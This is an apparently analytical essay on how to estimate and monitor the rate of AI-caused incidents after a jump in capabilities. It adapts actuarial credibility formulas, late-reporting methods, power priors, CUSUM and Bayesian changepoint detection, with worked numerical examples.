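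*An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* (Mahler, 1986) found as a rule of thumb that the standard for full credibility is roughly eight times K, with K measured in claims. In the worked case K is three months, or 2 incidents at the experts' rate, so the matching standard is about 16 incidents. The usual standard of 1,082 would imply a K of about 135 incidents, which gives the experts' estimate as much weight as 17 years of observing the new systems at 8 incidents a year.

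Exposure enters as it does in the Bühlmann–Straub version. Suppose use doubled at the jump, and the experts meant 8 incidents a year at the old level of use. Six months at double use then count as a full year of exposure. The estimate is 4 ÷ 1.25, or 3.2 incidents a year at the old level of use, and 6.4 at the new one. If the experts had already allowed for the doubling, the estimate stays at 5.3 incidents a year. Whoever makes the estimate therefore has to ask the experts what level of use they assumed.

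### When there have been no incidents

For many of the worst AI harms, the count is zero. The observed rate is then also zero, which nobody should take literally. The upper limit that an empty record sets follows from the Poisson formula, in which the probability of no incidents in t years is e^(−λt). Setting this to 5% gives λt = 3.0, so at 95% confidence

λ ≤ 3 ÷ t

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the earlier limit of 0.6 incidents a year after five years without one. The rule works for other measures of exposure too, so 10,000 deployments without an incident give an upper limit on the rate of 3 in 10,000. If use grows to a million deployments a year, that limit allows 300 incidents a year.

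After a jump, the old upper limit on the incident rate no longer applies, and the count of incident-free time restarts at the change point. Six months without an incident on the new systems only limit the rate to 6 a year, ten times the old figure, and it takes five incident-free years to get back to 0.6. If a new jump comes every six months and each one restarts the count, the limit never falls below 6 a year, however long the run without an incident. An estimator could keep the old limit only by arguing that the new capability doesn't affect this kind of harm. That argument has to come from knowledge of how the harm happens, not from the incident record.

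Missing reports also weaken the limit. If a public catalogue records only one incident in ten, five years with no recorded incidents are equivalent to six months of complete observation, and the limit is again 6 incidents a year.

A prior helps most when the count is zero. If no incidents had occurred in the first six months of the worked case, the gamma–Poisson formula would give 2 ÷ 0.75, or 2.7 incidents a year. That is two thirds below the experts' estimate of 8, a large drop for six months without incidents, but still well above zero.

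### Incidents that surface late

Some incidents happen in one month and become public a year later, so the latest count is nearly always too low. Insurers have to set money aside for such claims. In 1972 Bornhuetter and Ferguson, in *The Actuary and IBNR*, described a method that now carries their names. (IBNR stands for "incurred but not reported".) It keeps the reported losses as they are and uses the prior estimate only for the part that hasn't surfaced yet:

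final total = reported losses + share not yet reported × expected losses

In their invented example, claims from accidents in 1971 came to $4.25 million by the end of that year. In earlier years, final losses had been 1.65 times the losses reported by the end of the first year, so about 60.6% of the 1971 losses had been reported and 39.4% were still to come. The insurer had expected total losses of $7.6 million. The method therefore adds 39.4% of $7.6 million, or about $3.0 million, to the reported losses, for a total of $7.2 million. Multiplying the reported losses by 1.65 instead gives $7.0 million.

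The result is again a weighted average, with a weight of 60.6% on the total scaled up from reports and 39.4% on the prior estimate, so Z is the share already reported. This method is more stable than scaling up, because one unlucky claim of $1 million adds $1 million to the total instead of $1.65 million. Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommended it for thin data and for new lines of business, and AI incidents fit both descriptions.

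Suppose the 2 incidents in the worked case are only those reported so far, and that 60% are normally reported by this point. The experts expected 4 incidents in six months, so the method gives 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.6 incidents for the period. This estimates how many incidents happened, but doesn't account for the role of chance in that number. Once every report is in, the method gives the data full weight (Z = 1), even if the count is only 2.

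An analyst can combine the two methods to estimate the underlying rate by reducing the exposure to allow for late reports. Six months at 60% reporting count as 3.6 months, or 0.3 years, of complete observation. The gamma–Poisson estimate becomes (2 + 2) ÷ (0.25 + 0.3), or 7.3 a year instead of 5.3. In the worked case, allowing for late reports changes the estimate more than doubling the experts' confidence does.

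The 60% is an estimate from past data, and a jump in capabilities can change the true share. If journalists look harder for incidents after a famous release, perhaps 90% surface in time, and the estimate becomes 5.7. If the share falls instead, using 60% makes the estimate too low. In another of Bornhuetter and Ferguson's examples, more claims surface late than before while the business grows by 30% a year, and an insurer that projects from the latest year alone sets aside $1.95 million when it needs $3.04 million.

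### A fixed rate and a class of comparable risks

All these formulas assume that the true rate stays the same while the data come in. OpenActTexts explicitly assumes that a policyholder's yearly losses come from one distribution because exposure to loss does not change. Bühlmann wrote in 1967 that, as far as he knew, actuaries had always assumed that each risk was "homogeneous in time". He praised a new paper by Fritz Bichsel that let risks change at random, and suggested also studying changes that follow a trend.

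A jump breaks the assumption of a constant rate, but Z rises with the length of the record whether or not the old data still apply. Suppose the true rate goes from 2 a year to 8 after five years, and an estimator keeps pooling all the data. Six months after the jump, there will be about 14 incidents in 5.5 years, or about 2.5 a year. The pooled estimate needs five years at the new rate to reach 5 a year. A longer record before the jump would slow it further.

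Actuaries have long known that old data can become outdated. One reason Longley-Cook gave against simply pooling old and new claims is that trends may have made the old rate "partially obsolete". Mowbray warned in 1914 that even a dependable rate would predict the next period only if conditions stayed the same, and suggested treating an unusually large deviation as a sign that they had changed. He also excluded industries such as coal mining and blasting, where one catastrophe can outweigh years of ordinary accidents. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about harms of that kind.

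The other assumption is that the prior is the average of a class of comparable risks. With enough customers, an insurer can measure K. Mahler and Dean give an example in which the number of claims per customer has a mean of 0.652 and a variance of 0.989. If each customer's claims are Poisson, chance accounts for 0.652 of the variance, and the remaining 0.337 comes from real differences between customers. K is then 0.652 ÷ 0.337, or about 1.9 years. For AI after a jump, there is no large class of similar cases to measure, so the three months in the worked case come only from the width of the experts' range.

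Longley-Cook quotes the actuary Arthur Bailey, who observed that an insurer revises thousands of rates, so its estimates only need to be right on average across a group. For example, overcharging one machine shop makes up for undercharging another. An AI risk estimator who sets one harm rate after one jump in capabilities has no other rates to offset a mistake.

New data will correct a wrong prior, but the more confident the experts were, the slower the correction. Suppose the jump changed nothing and the true rate is still 2 incidents a year. After a year with 2 incidents, the prior from the worked case gives an estimate of 3.2. If the experts had given the narrow range of 4 to 13, the estimate would be 5, two and a half times the true rate.

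## How much should data from before the jump still count?

The estimate of 5.3 incidents a year in the worked case leaves out the ten incidents from before the jump. Leaving them out wastes most of the data if the jump barely changed the incident rate, but including them makes the estimate too low if the rate rose a lot. If the estimator already knows when the jump happened, as with hacking and April 2026, the right weight for the old incidents depends mainly on how much the rate changed.

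### Bias against noise

The old record measures the old rate precisely, and the new data measure the new rate badly. An estimator can average the two, giving the old mean a weight w and the new mean 1 − w. The average leans towards the old rate, which is bias, and it also varies by chance, which is noise. Let d be the size of the break, meaning the difference between the true rates before and after the jump, and let V_old and V_new be the variances of the two means. The expected squared error is then

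w² × (d² + V_old) + (1 − w)² × V_new

Raising w increases the first term and shrinks the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance:

w × (d² + V_old) = (1 − w) × V_new, so w = V_new ÷ (d² + V_old + V_new)

For Poisson counts, the variance of an observed rate is roughly the number of incidents divided by the square of the number of years observed. So V_old is 10 ÷ 5², or 0.4, and V_new is 2 ÷ 0.5², or 8.

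| Size of the break, per year | Weight on the old record | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 65% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 18% | 3.6 |

After a break, the length of the old record has little effect on its weight. If the break is 2 incidents a year, extending the old record to a hundred years would raise its weight only from 65% to 67%. But five years of new data at 4 incidents a year would reduce the old record's weight to 15%.

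Economists worked on this problem because they often forecast from series that have recently changed. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed for regression models that including some data from before a break can give better forecasts than using only the data since, which was the standard advice. The older data add bias, but the error this causes can be smaller than the error they remove by reducing noise. They are most useful when the break is small, when little time has passed since, and when the data are noisier after the break than before. Poisson counts get noisier as the rate rises. If the true rate has gone to 8 a year, V_new is 16 instead of the 8 estimated from two incidents, and the old record should get 31% of the weight instead of 18%.

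Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the best weight for each observation. Their weights for the old observations add up to the formula above. Their example has 100 observations, with the break after the 95th. When the break is half the standard deviation of the noise, the best weights cut the squared forecast error by 10% compared with weighting all 100 equally, and using only the five new observations cuts it by 3%. When the break is twice the standard deviation, both methods cut the error by 74%, so the old data add almost nothing. In the worked case, breaks of 2 and 6 a year are about 0.7 and 2.1 times the standard deviation of the noise in a six-month rate.

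After several jumps, the newest data do not always deserve the most weight. Suppose a harm rate goes from 2 to 8 after one jump and then to 5 after a second, perhaps because defences improve. The first period's rate is 3 below the current one and the second's is 3 above it, so averaging the two gives the correct rate. An estimator would have to know the sizes of both changes in the rate to choose weights this way.

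### Where the size of the break comes from

The formula uses only the square of d, so it suits an estimator who has some idea how large the change was but not which way it went. Someone sure that the rate had risen by 6 should add 6 to the old rate, which gives 8 with a variance of 0.4. Asking experts for a multiplier on the old rate also adjusts that rate for the expected change.

The incident data provide very little information about d when the jump is recent. In the worked case, the observed difference is 4 − 2 = 2 a year, with a standard error of √8.4, or about 2.9. The 95% interval runs from about −3.7 to 7.7, which includes both no change and the experts' estimated rise of 6. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that, in general, the date of a break may be easy to find while its size is not, because few observations follow it. Once there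 are enough new observations to measure d well, there are also enough to forecast from them alone.

While data are thin, d has to come from judgment about the harm. One way to set it is to start from the size of the capability jump. If the harm rate doubles every year, as assumed earlier, a seven-month lead makes d about 1, and the old record keeps 85% of its weight. Someone who thinks the model has crossed a threshold would set d at 6 and give the old record far less weight.

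Someone unsure which of these is right can compare how large an error each wrong choice would cause. The table shows the estimate's typical error (the square root of the expected squared error), in incidents a year, for three possible true rates.

| Weight on the old record | True rate still 2 | True rate now 4 | True rate now 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 18% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
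| 0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

A weight of 18% beats discarding the record at all three rates. A weight of 65% does much better if the rate has barely changed, and at a true rate of 8 it is only slightly worse than discarding. All the errors in the last column are large, though, because the old record comes from before the jump and the new one is too short to provide much evidence about a rate of 8.

### Rates that keep moving

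The formula assumes one clean break. A harm rate can also drift, for example as companies gradually replace old models with new ones. Actuaries have a version of credibility theory for customers whose true risk shifts over time. Jones and Gerber (1975), in *Credibility Formulas of the Updating Type*, studied premiums that an insurer updates each year by the rule

new premium = (1 − Z) × last year's premium + Z × last year's claims

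Suppose the customer's true rate takes a random step each year. Let U be the variance of the insurer's uncertainty about the current rate, and V the variance that chance adds to a year's claims. Each year the insurer calculates

Z = U ÷ (U + V), then next year's U = V × U ÷ (U + V) + variance of the step

The new U is the uncertainty that remains after the year's claims plus the variance of the step. If the steps are zero, U shrinks every year, Z shrinks with it, and all past years end up with equal weight. If the steps always have the same variance, Z settles at a constant and the weight on older years falls geometrically. For example, with V at 2 and a step variance of 0.5, Z settles at 39%, and the latest four years get weights of 39%, 24%, 15% and 9%.

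The steps need not be equal, which makes the method useful for a jump. In the worked case, U is 0.4 just before the jump. If the estimator adds a single step with a variance of 36, the square of a break of 6, U becomes 36.4 and Z becomes 36.4 ÷ (36.4 + 8), or 82%. The old record keeps the other 18%, the same share the earlier formula gives. If nothing else changes in the following six months, the old record's share falls to about 10%.

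Mahler (1990), in *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters*, tested credibility theory on baseball results from 1901 to 1960, treating 16 teams as insured businesses and the share of games each lost as its claims. The correlation between the teams' results was about 0.64 for consecutive seasons and about 0.3 for seasons five years apart, and it was no longer significant at about ten years. The best forecast from a single past season gave that season about two thirds of the weight and the league average of 50% the rest. Weighting ten past seasons equally made the squared error about a third larger than using one. Even the best separate weights for ten seasons improved on a single season by only about a tenth.

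Delay in the data hurt the forecasts more than small errors in the weights did. When the latest available season was a year older, the best weight on it fell from 68% to 51% in one of the two leagues, and the forecasts got much worse. Weights near the best one did about as well, so working out a weight to the nearest percent adds little. For AI harms, this suggests that work on faster incident reporting would improve estimates more than work on refining w.

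Mahler could measure how quickly old team results lose relevance, but someone estimating AI incident rates cannot do this with only one recent jump. Teams also change gradually as players come and go. Geometric weights, which decline smoothly with the age of the data, suit gradual change but do badly after a sudden one. In a 100-observation example from Pesaran and colleagues, with a break twice the size of the noise, smoothly declining weights cut the error by 13%, while weights that drop sharply at the break cut it by 74%.

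Forecasters can get a similar effect without choosing a variance for each step. The statisticians Mike West and Jeff Harrison use a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the information in past data before each new period. In the gamma–Poisson calculation, the forecaster multiplies both the shape and the rate of the distribution by δ, then adds the new incidents and the new exposure. Discounting widens the range without changing the mean. With a yearly δ of 0.8, past data never count for more than 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 years of observation, however long the record.

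West and Harrison also let forecasters intervene when they know that something important has happened. The forecaster widens the uncertainty once, by much more than the routine discount does, and then goes back to the usual factor. In the worked case, the old record corresponds to a gamma distribution with shape 10 and rate 5, which has a 90% range of 1.1 to 3.1 incidents a year. Applying a δ of 0.1 at the jump reduces the shape to 1 and the rate to 0.5, which gives a range of 0.1 to 6.0. After 2 incidents in six months, the estimate is 3 ÷ 1, or 3.0 a year.

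Widening the distribution leaves its mean at 2 and puts only a 2% chance on a rate above 8. Taking the experts seriously therefore requires raising the mean as well. Discounting the old record to three months of observation and raising its mean to 8 gives exactly the experts' prior.

### Old incidents as fractions of new ones

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they want to add patients from an earlier trial to a new one. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed raising the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those data at each possible value of the unknown rate, to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

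prior for the new study ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a₀ × initial prior

At a₀ = 0 the old data drop out, and at a₀ = 1 they count in full. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains the power as a head count: with n₀ patients in the old trial, the analysis borrows a₀ × n₀ of them. For incidents the arithmetic is just as simple, because the power multiplies both the number of incidents and the years. At a₀ = 0.1, 10 incidents in 5 years become 1 incident in six months. With the experts' gamma distribution as the initial prior, the estimate is

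(2 + 10a₀ + 2) ÷ (0.25 + 5a₀ + 0.5)

| a₀ | Old record counts as | Estimate per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 5.3 | 1.8 to 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 incident in 6 months | 4.0 | 1.6 to 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 incidents in 2.5 years | 2.8 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| 1 | 10 incidents in 5 years | 2.4 | 1.5 to 3.6 |

The estimate changes most at small values of a₀, because even a tenth of the old record is as long as all the new data. In an estimate that leaves out expert judgment, counting old incidents at half weight (a₀ = 0.5) gives the old mean 83% of the weight and the new mean 17%. By the bias–variance formula, that is right only if the break was about 1 incident a year. A break of about 2.8 a year calls for an a₀ of 0.1, and a break of 6 calls for about 0.02.

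*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, which applies the method to two studies of drug treatment, gives two reasons to discount old data. The old data may come from different conditions, and a very large old data set may swamp a small new one. After a capability jump, only the first reason is good. If the incident rate has not changed, a long record should swamp six months of new incidents.

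### Two hypotheses instead of one average

One drawback of a fixed a₀ is that it stays the same whether the new incidents agree with the old record or contradict it. Suppose 6 incidents instead of 2 had occurred in the first six months, a rate of 12 a year. With a₀ at 0.5, the estimate would be 13 ÷ 3.25, or 4.0 a year, a third of the observed rate.

The robust mixture prior avoids this. Clinical statisticians use it when they have control groups from earlier trials and want to enrol fewer new patients. They measure how much results differ between the earlier trials and use that to build a prior for the next one. Schmidli and colleagues suggested in 2014 adding a vague component to this prior, as Novartis' case study *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach* explains. If the new patients resemble the old ones, the analysis relies on the old data, and if they don't, the weight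 shifts to the vague component. The case study adds that a mixture of gamma distributions can be used for rates. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools*, by Weber, Li and colleagues, describes software that also handles Poisson counts.

For a capability jump, an estimator can use the two sources already at hand. One hypothesis is that nothing changed, so the old record still describes the rate, with shape 10 and rate 5. The other is that the jump changed the rate, so the experts' distribution describes it, with shape 2 and rate 0.25. Suppose the estimator starts with even odds. Averaging the Poisson formula over a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β gives the probability of k incidents in t years:

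P(k) = (α + k − 1)! ÷ ((α − 1)! × k!) × (β ÷ (β + t))^α × (t ÷ (β + t))^k

Under "no change", the probability of seeing 2 incidents in six months is 55 × (5 ÷ 5.5)¹⁰ × (0.5 ÷ 5.5)², or 17.5%. Under "jump", it is 3 × (1/3)² × (2/3)², or 14.8%. The ratio of the two, called the Bayes factor, is about 1.2 in favour of "no change", which raises the probability of "no change" only from 50% to 54%. The estimated rate is 12 ÷ 5.5, or 2.2 incidents a year, under "no change" and 5.3, as before, under "jump". Weighting these estimates by the probabilities of "no change" and "jump" gives 3.6 a year.

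| Incidents in six months | Odds after the data | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 to 1 for no change | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 to 1 for no change | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 for no change | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 to 1 for a jump | 5.3 |
| 4 | 5.8 to 1 for a jump | 7.2 |
| 6 | 63 to 1 for a jump | 10.5 |

With 6 incidents, the old record has almost no influence on the estimate, and the estimator never had to choose a discount. With 2, the odds that the jump changed the rate stay close to where they started. Someone who began with a 20% chance of a change would estimate 2.7 incidents a year, and someone who began with 80% would estimate 4.6.

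The estimate of 3.6 averages two quite different situations and has a 90% range of about 1.4 to 8.7. An insurer who wants the expected number of claims can use the average. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model may care more about the 46% chance that the experts' higher distribution applies.

The width of the experts' distribution also matters. If the experts had kept their mean of 8 but given a range of 0.03 to 31, the same 2 incidents would favour no change by 1.8 to 1. A hypothesis that spreads its probability over very high and very low rates assigns little probability to any particular count, so vague expert estimates make the old record look like a better guide than it is. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) covers how to set such parameters in medical trials. Without a series of earlier jumps to learn from, someone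 estimating AI incident rates has to set both the starting odds and the width by judgment.

The mixture also covers only two possibilities, and neither fits well if the rate has risen modestly, to 3 a year. The experts' distribution is wide enough to include 3, so the estimate will approach 3 as data accumulate, but more slowly than it would with a component built for small changes. An estimator could add a third component for a rate that follows the capability trend, but would then have to justify a third starting probability.

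### Counting the record twice

Using the power-prior table above with expert estimates can count the old data twice. Ibrahim and Chen define the initial prior as what someone believed before seeing the old data, but experts on AI risk have nearly always seen the incident record or heard about its most prominent cases. If they began with 2 incidents a year and quadrupled it to reach 8, their estimate already reflects the record. Adding the record again at a₀ = 0.5 pulls the estimate back towards a rate they considered and rejected.

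In that case, a₀ should be 0 and the estimate is 5.3. The lower rows of the table apply only if the experts formed their view without using the record, for instance from test results and the number of likely attackers.

When the experts agree with the record, counting it twice leaves the mean unchanged but makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Suppose they had looked at the ten incidents, concluded that nothing had changed and given the matching distribution, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 3.1 incidents a year. An estimator who added the record again would have 20 incidents in 10 years and a range of 1.3 to 2.8. The range is narrower only because the same five years were counted twice. The same problem can arise when several experts have all read the same catalogue and the estimator treats their answers as independent.

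The mixture can also double-count in a less obvious way. The experts' range goes down to 1.4 a year, perhaps because they allowed for the possibility that the jump changed nothing. The estimator then allows for it again by giving even odds that the rate has changed. To avoid this, the estimator has to ask the experts separately how likely it is that the rate has changed and what the rate would be if it has. The second answer should leave out the possibility of no change. With a multiplier, the experts estimate only the change, and the estimator counts the record once.

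### Fitting the discount to a handful of incidents

Every method so far needs a discount that someone has to defend, and two incidents are too few to estimate it from the data instead. Under the power prior with the experts' initial distribution, the probability of seeing exactly 2 incidents in six months is 15% at a₀ = 0, 21% at 0.1, 21% at 0.5 and 20% at 1. These probabilities are too similar to favor one value of a₀ much over another, even though the estimates at those values fall from 5.3 to 2.4.

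Estimating d from the same data fails in a different way. The two observed rates differ by 2, so the squared difference is 4. But even if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce an average squared difference of 8.4, the sum of the two variances. Subtracting 8.4 from 4 leaves −4.4. An automatic rule would round this up to zero and give the old record 95% of the weight, which treats a lack of evidence for a break as evidence that there was none.

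Larger data sets do not remove the problem. Ibrahim and Chen fitted a₀ for a trial of the AIDS drug AZT with 183 patients, using an earlier trial with 823 patients as the old data. They tried five priors for a₀, and its fitted value ranged from 0.02 to 0.53, equivalent to borrowing between about 16 and 436 patients from the earlier trial. The 95% interval for the drug's effect excluded zero only at the highest value. So the conclusion that the drug worked depended on the choice of prior for a₀, which the new trial could not settle.

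A fitted a₀ also does not reliably reach 1, or full weight, when it should. Pawel, Aust and colleagues proved in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that, for normal and binomial data, the fitted value does not settle at 1 even when the new data perfectly mirror the old and both samples are very large.

Pesaran and colleagues forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009. Forecasts that relied on estimated breaks did poorly because the estimates were too imprecise. The best forecasts used weights averaged over many possible break dates. The researchers also found that an error about the date of a break usually does more harm than an error about its size. An estimator who can date a jump from evidence outside the incident data, such as the release of a model, therefore removes the more damaging of the two uncertainties.

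The practical alternative to fitting a₀, the weight given to past data, is to fix several values in advance and report the result for each, as *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* describes. In the worked case, that means showing 5.3, 4.0, 2.8 and 2.4 side by side, with the reasons for preferring one. An insurer that would charge the same premium at 2.4 and 5.3 needs no further analysis. Otherwise, it has to justify a particular weight based on how the harm happens, which systems cause it and whether the new capability removes an obstacle that used to stop most attempts.

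## How soon can incident counts show that the risk has changed?

A few years of new incidents would settle the choice between estimates of 2.4 and 5.3 incidents a year better than any argument about weights. The number of years needed depends on how often incidents happen, how much the rate has changed and how many false alarms the person making the estimate will accept.

### False alarms and missed changes

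Suppose the estimator raises an alarm if the number of incidents in the first full year after the jump reaches a set threshold. If the rate is still 2 a year and the count reaches the threshold by chance, the alarm is false. If the rate has risen but the count stays below the threshold, the estimator misses the change. The Poisson formula gives the probability of each error.

| Alarm at | False alarm if the rate is still 2 | Catches a rise to 4 | Catches a rise to 8 |
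|---|---|---|---|
| 4 incidents | 14% | 57% | 96% |
| 5 incidents | 5.3% | 37% | 90% |
| 6 incidents | 1.7% | 21% | 81% |
| 7 incidents | 0.5% | 11% | 69% |

By convention, a test may give a false alarm at most 5% of the time. A threshold of five incidents would slightly exceed that limit, so the threshold is six. The test's power, meaning the probability that it detects a real change in a given year, is 81% if the harm rate has quadrupled but only 21% if it has doubled.

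The 5% convention limits only false alarms. It suits a scientist who wants to avoid announcing an effect that isn't there, but a regulator worried about a severe harm might prefer to act at four incidents and accept a false alarm about every seven years.

The old rate of 2 a year is an estimate from ten incidents in five years. To allow for this, the estimator can pool the old and new incidents and calculate how likely it is that so many would fall in the latest year if the rate had not changed. If 6 incidents follow the 10 old ones, there are 16 in six years, and with no change each had a one-in-six chance of falling in the last. The chance that six or more did is 3.8%, so six incidents are still enough to show a change, but by a smaller margin.

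In the worked case only six months have passed. The alarm would then need four incidents, and there have been two. But even if the rate had quadrupled, there was a 43% chance of seeing fewer than four, so the lack of an alarm is poor evidence that nothing has changed. Watching for longer helps a great deal:

| Time since the jump | Alarm at | Catches a doubling | Catches a quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|
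| 6 months | 4 incidents | 14% | 57% |
| 1 year | 6 incidents | 21% | 81% |
| 2 years | 9 incidents | 41% | 98% |
| 5 years | 16 incidents | 84% | nearly 100% |

Power in these calculations depends only on the expected number of incidents, so for events ten times rarer, the same power takes ten times as long. At a baseline of 0.2 incidents a year, at least one occurs in 18% of years even when the risk hasn't changed, so the alarm threshold has to be two. With that threshold, the alarm would go off in only 19% of years if the rate quadrupled and 6% if it doubled.

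### Page's running score

An annual test ignores incidents from earlier years. If five incidents occurred every year, an alarm set at six a year would never go off, even though the rate would be two and a half times the old one. Sequential methods keep a running score instead. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces them from the factory control charts of the 1920s and 1930s to CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It describes the central problem as a trade-off between too many false alarms from a "trigger-happy" rule and late detection from a cautious one.

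To use the CUSUM, an estimator chooses the old rate λ₀ and a raised rate λ₁ worth detecting. After each period of t years with k incidents, the estimator updates the score:

new score = max(0, old score + k × ln(λ₁ ÷ λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀) × t)

The amount added to the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the new count's probability at the raised rate to its probability at the old rate. The estimator raises the alarm when the score reaches a chosen limit. The score can't go below zero, so a long quiet spell before the change doesn't delay the alarm.

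For a rise from 2 to 8 incidents a year, each incident adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the score, and each month subtracts 0.5. Suppose the two incidents in the worked case came at the end of the second and fifth months. The score jumps to 1.39, falls back to zero just before the second incident, jumps to 1.39 again and stands at 0.89 after six months, well below the alarm limit of 4.85. If an incident came at the end of every month, the alarm would go off at the fifth incident.

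With that limit, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 60 years, as often as the annual test. It detects a quadrupling after about 10 months on average, while the annual test takes about 15 months even if the change happens at the start of a counting year. For a doubling the gain is small, with the CUSUM taking about 4.3 years and the annual test about 4.7. If use of the systems is growing, the estimator should increase the amount subtracted each month in proportion to use, because otherwise growth in use alone will set off the alarm.

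### Lorden's bound

No rule can do much better. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when the average time between false alarms is long, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(years between false alarms) ÷ information per year

Lorden also showed that Page's CUSUM comes close to this limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to text from AI models, explains the formula in terms of evidence. To keep false alarms rare, a detector must collect a fixed amount of evidence before it raises an alarm, and each observation after the change supplies a certain amount on average.

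For Poisson counts, the information per year is the average yearly rise in the CUSUM's score after the change, before the floor at zero comes into play:

information = λ₁ × ln(λ₁ ÷ λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

If the rate doubles from 2 to 4, that is 4 × 0.693 − 2, or 0.77 a year. If it quadruples to 8, it is 8 × 1.386 − 6, or 5.09, so a quadrupling can be detected more than six times as fast as a doubling. With a false alarm every 60 years, the formula gives a delay of about 5.3 years for a doubling and 10 months for a quadrupling. The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms and can be rough when the interval between them is short. The CUSUM, for example, takes 4.3 years to detect a doubling, a year less than the formula gives.

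The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making false alarms rarer adds relatively little delay when the change is large. Reducing them from one in 60 years to one in 600 adds about five months to the delay in detecting a quadrupling, but three years for a doubling.

Rarity delays detection far more. At a baseline of 0.2 incidents a year, a quadrupling yields 0.51 units of information a year instead of 5.09, because there are a tenth as many incidents. The same CUSUM rule takes 8.6 years to detect the change instead of 10 months, though its false alarms also become ten times rarer, at one in 600 years. An estimator who lowered the limit to get a false alarm about every 73 years would still wait 4.8 years on average. By then, companies would have replaced the systems that caused the change several times.

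The CUSUM also requires a guess at the new rate. Lorden proposed computing the score for every plausible size of change and using the highest. As the allowed rate of false alarms approaches zero, this performs as well as guessing the new rate correctly. With only two or three incidents, though, taking the highest of many scores makes a high score by chance more likely, so the alarm threshold has to be higher.

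### The chance that a change has happened

A CUSUM only gives an alarm or no alarm, but an estimator who has to produce a rate today needs the probability that the rate has changed. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a way to compute this as data arrive. The method tracks a probability for every possible run length, which is the time since the last change.

For each possible run length, the method stores a gamma distribution for the rate, based only on the incidents within that run. When a new count arrives, it computes how probable that count was under each distribution. It then splits each run into one case where the run continues and one where a change has just occurred and the run length returns to zero. It rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1 and adds the new count to the runs that continue. The forecast is an average over the run lengths,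 weighted by their probabilities, so old data lose weight as it becomes more likely that a change has come since. This extends the mixture of "no change" and "jump" from the worked case to every possible date of a change.

The split depends on a prior for how often changes happen. In the simplest version, the chance of a change in any period is 1/λ, where λ is the average number of periods between changes. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats λ as a sensitivity setting, since a smaller value makes the method quicker to infer a change. The choice of λ has a large effect when incidents are few. The table applies the method to the worked case, simplified by treating the five years before the jump as one run and allowing a change only at the start of the last six months.

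| Incidents in six months | A change every 2 years | Every 10 years | Every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 66% | 23% | 6% |
| 6 | 95% | 77% | 39% |

If six incidents occurred in six months, when a typical year used to have two, someone who thinks harm rates rarely change would still doubt that the rate had changed. Someone who expects a change with every other model release would be nearly certain that it had. With so few incidents, most of their disagreement comes from λ, how often each expects the rate to change.

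Assuming a constant chance of change also leaves out evidence from outside the count. For example, the April 2026 jump in hacking is a good reason to raise the chance of a change in that month and leave it low in others. The size of that increase is a matter of judgment, as are the mixture's starting odds.

### Coal mines and wars

British coal mines are the standard example of a change that shows clearly in the record. Between March 1851 and March 1962, 191 explosions and other accidents each killed ten or more people. Lopes (2014), in *Gibbs sampler*, fits a model with a single change at an unknown date. He estimates that the rate fell from 3.12 such accidents a year to 0.92 in about 1890, with a 95% interval for the date of 1886 to 1895.

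That conclusion relies on seventy years of hindsight. Detecting the change at the time would have been harder, as a CUSUM over the yearly counts shows. Suppose an observer somehow knew that the rate might drop from 3.1 to 0.9 a year, and set the alarm limit at ln 60. The score comes closest to a false alarm in 1855, after two low counts in a row. The average rate drops after 1891, and the alarm goes off at the end of 1897, six years later.

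Byrd, Nghiem and Cao (2017), in *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation*, ran the Bayesian method on the same series and found its real-time estimates very unstable. They then used later data to revise the earlier estimates. The estimates steadied with 15 years of later data, and with 25 or 30 years the method settled on the 41st year, 1891, as the date of the change. Dating a change in the rate may therefore take much longer than detecting it.

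The cause is less certain than the drop. Adams and MacKay mark the Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887 on their chart, and Byrd and colleagues link the change to it. *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018) reports an earlier analysis by Raftery and Akman, who dated the drop to between 1887 and 1895 and mentioned falling productivity and the founding of the Miners' Federation in 1889. It also notes that a more precise analysis would adjust for industry size. Without that adjustment, the series shows fewer disasters but not that mining became safer per worker.

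A change in risk is much harder to detect for wars. There have been few large wars between states since 1945, and scholars disagree about whether this "long peace" reflects a real change. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested this on the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, defining large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

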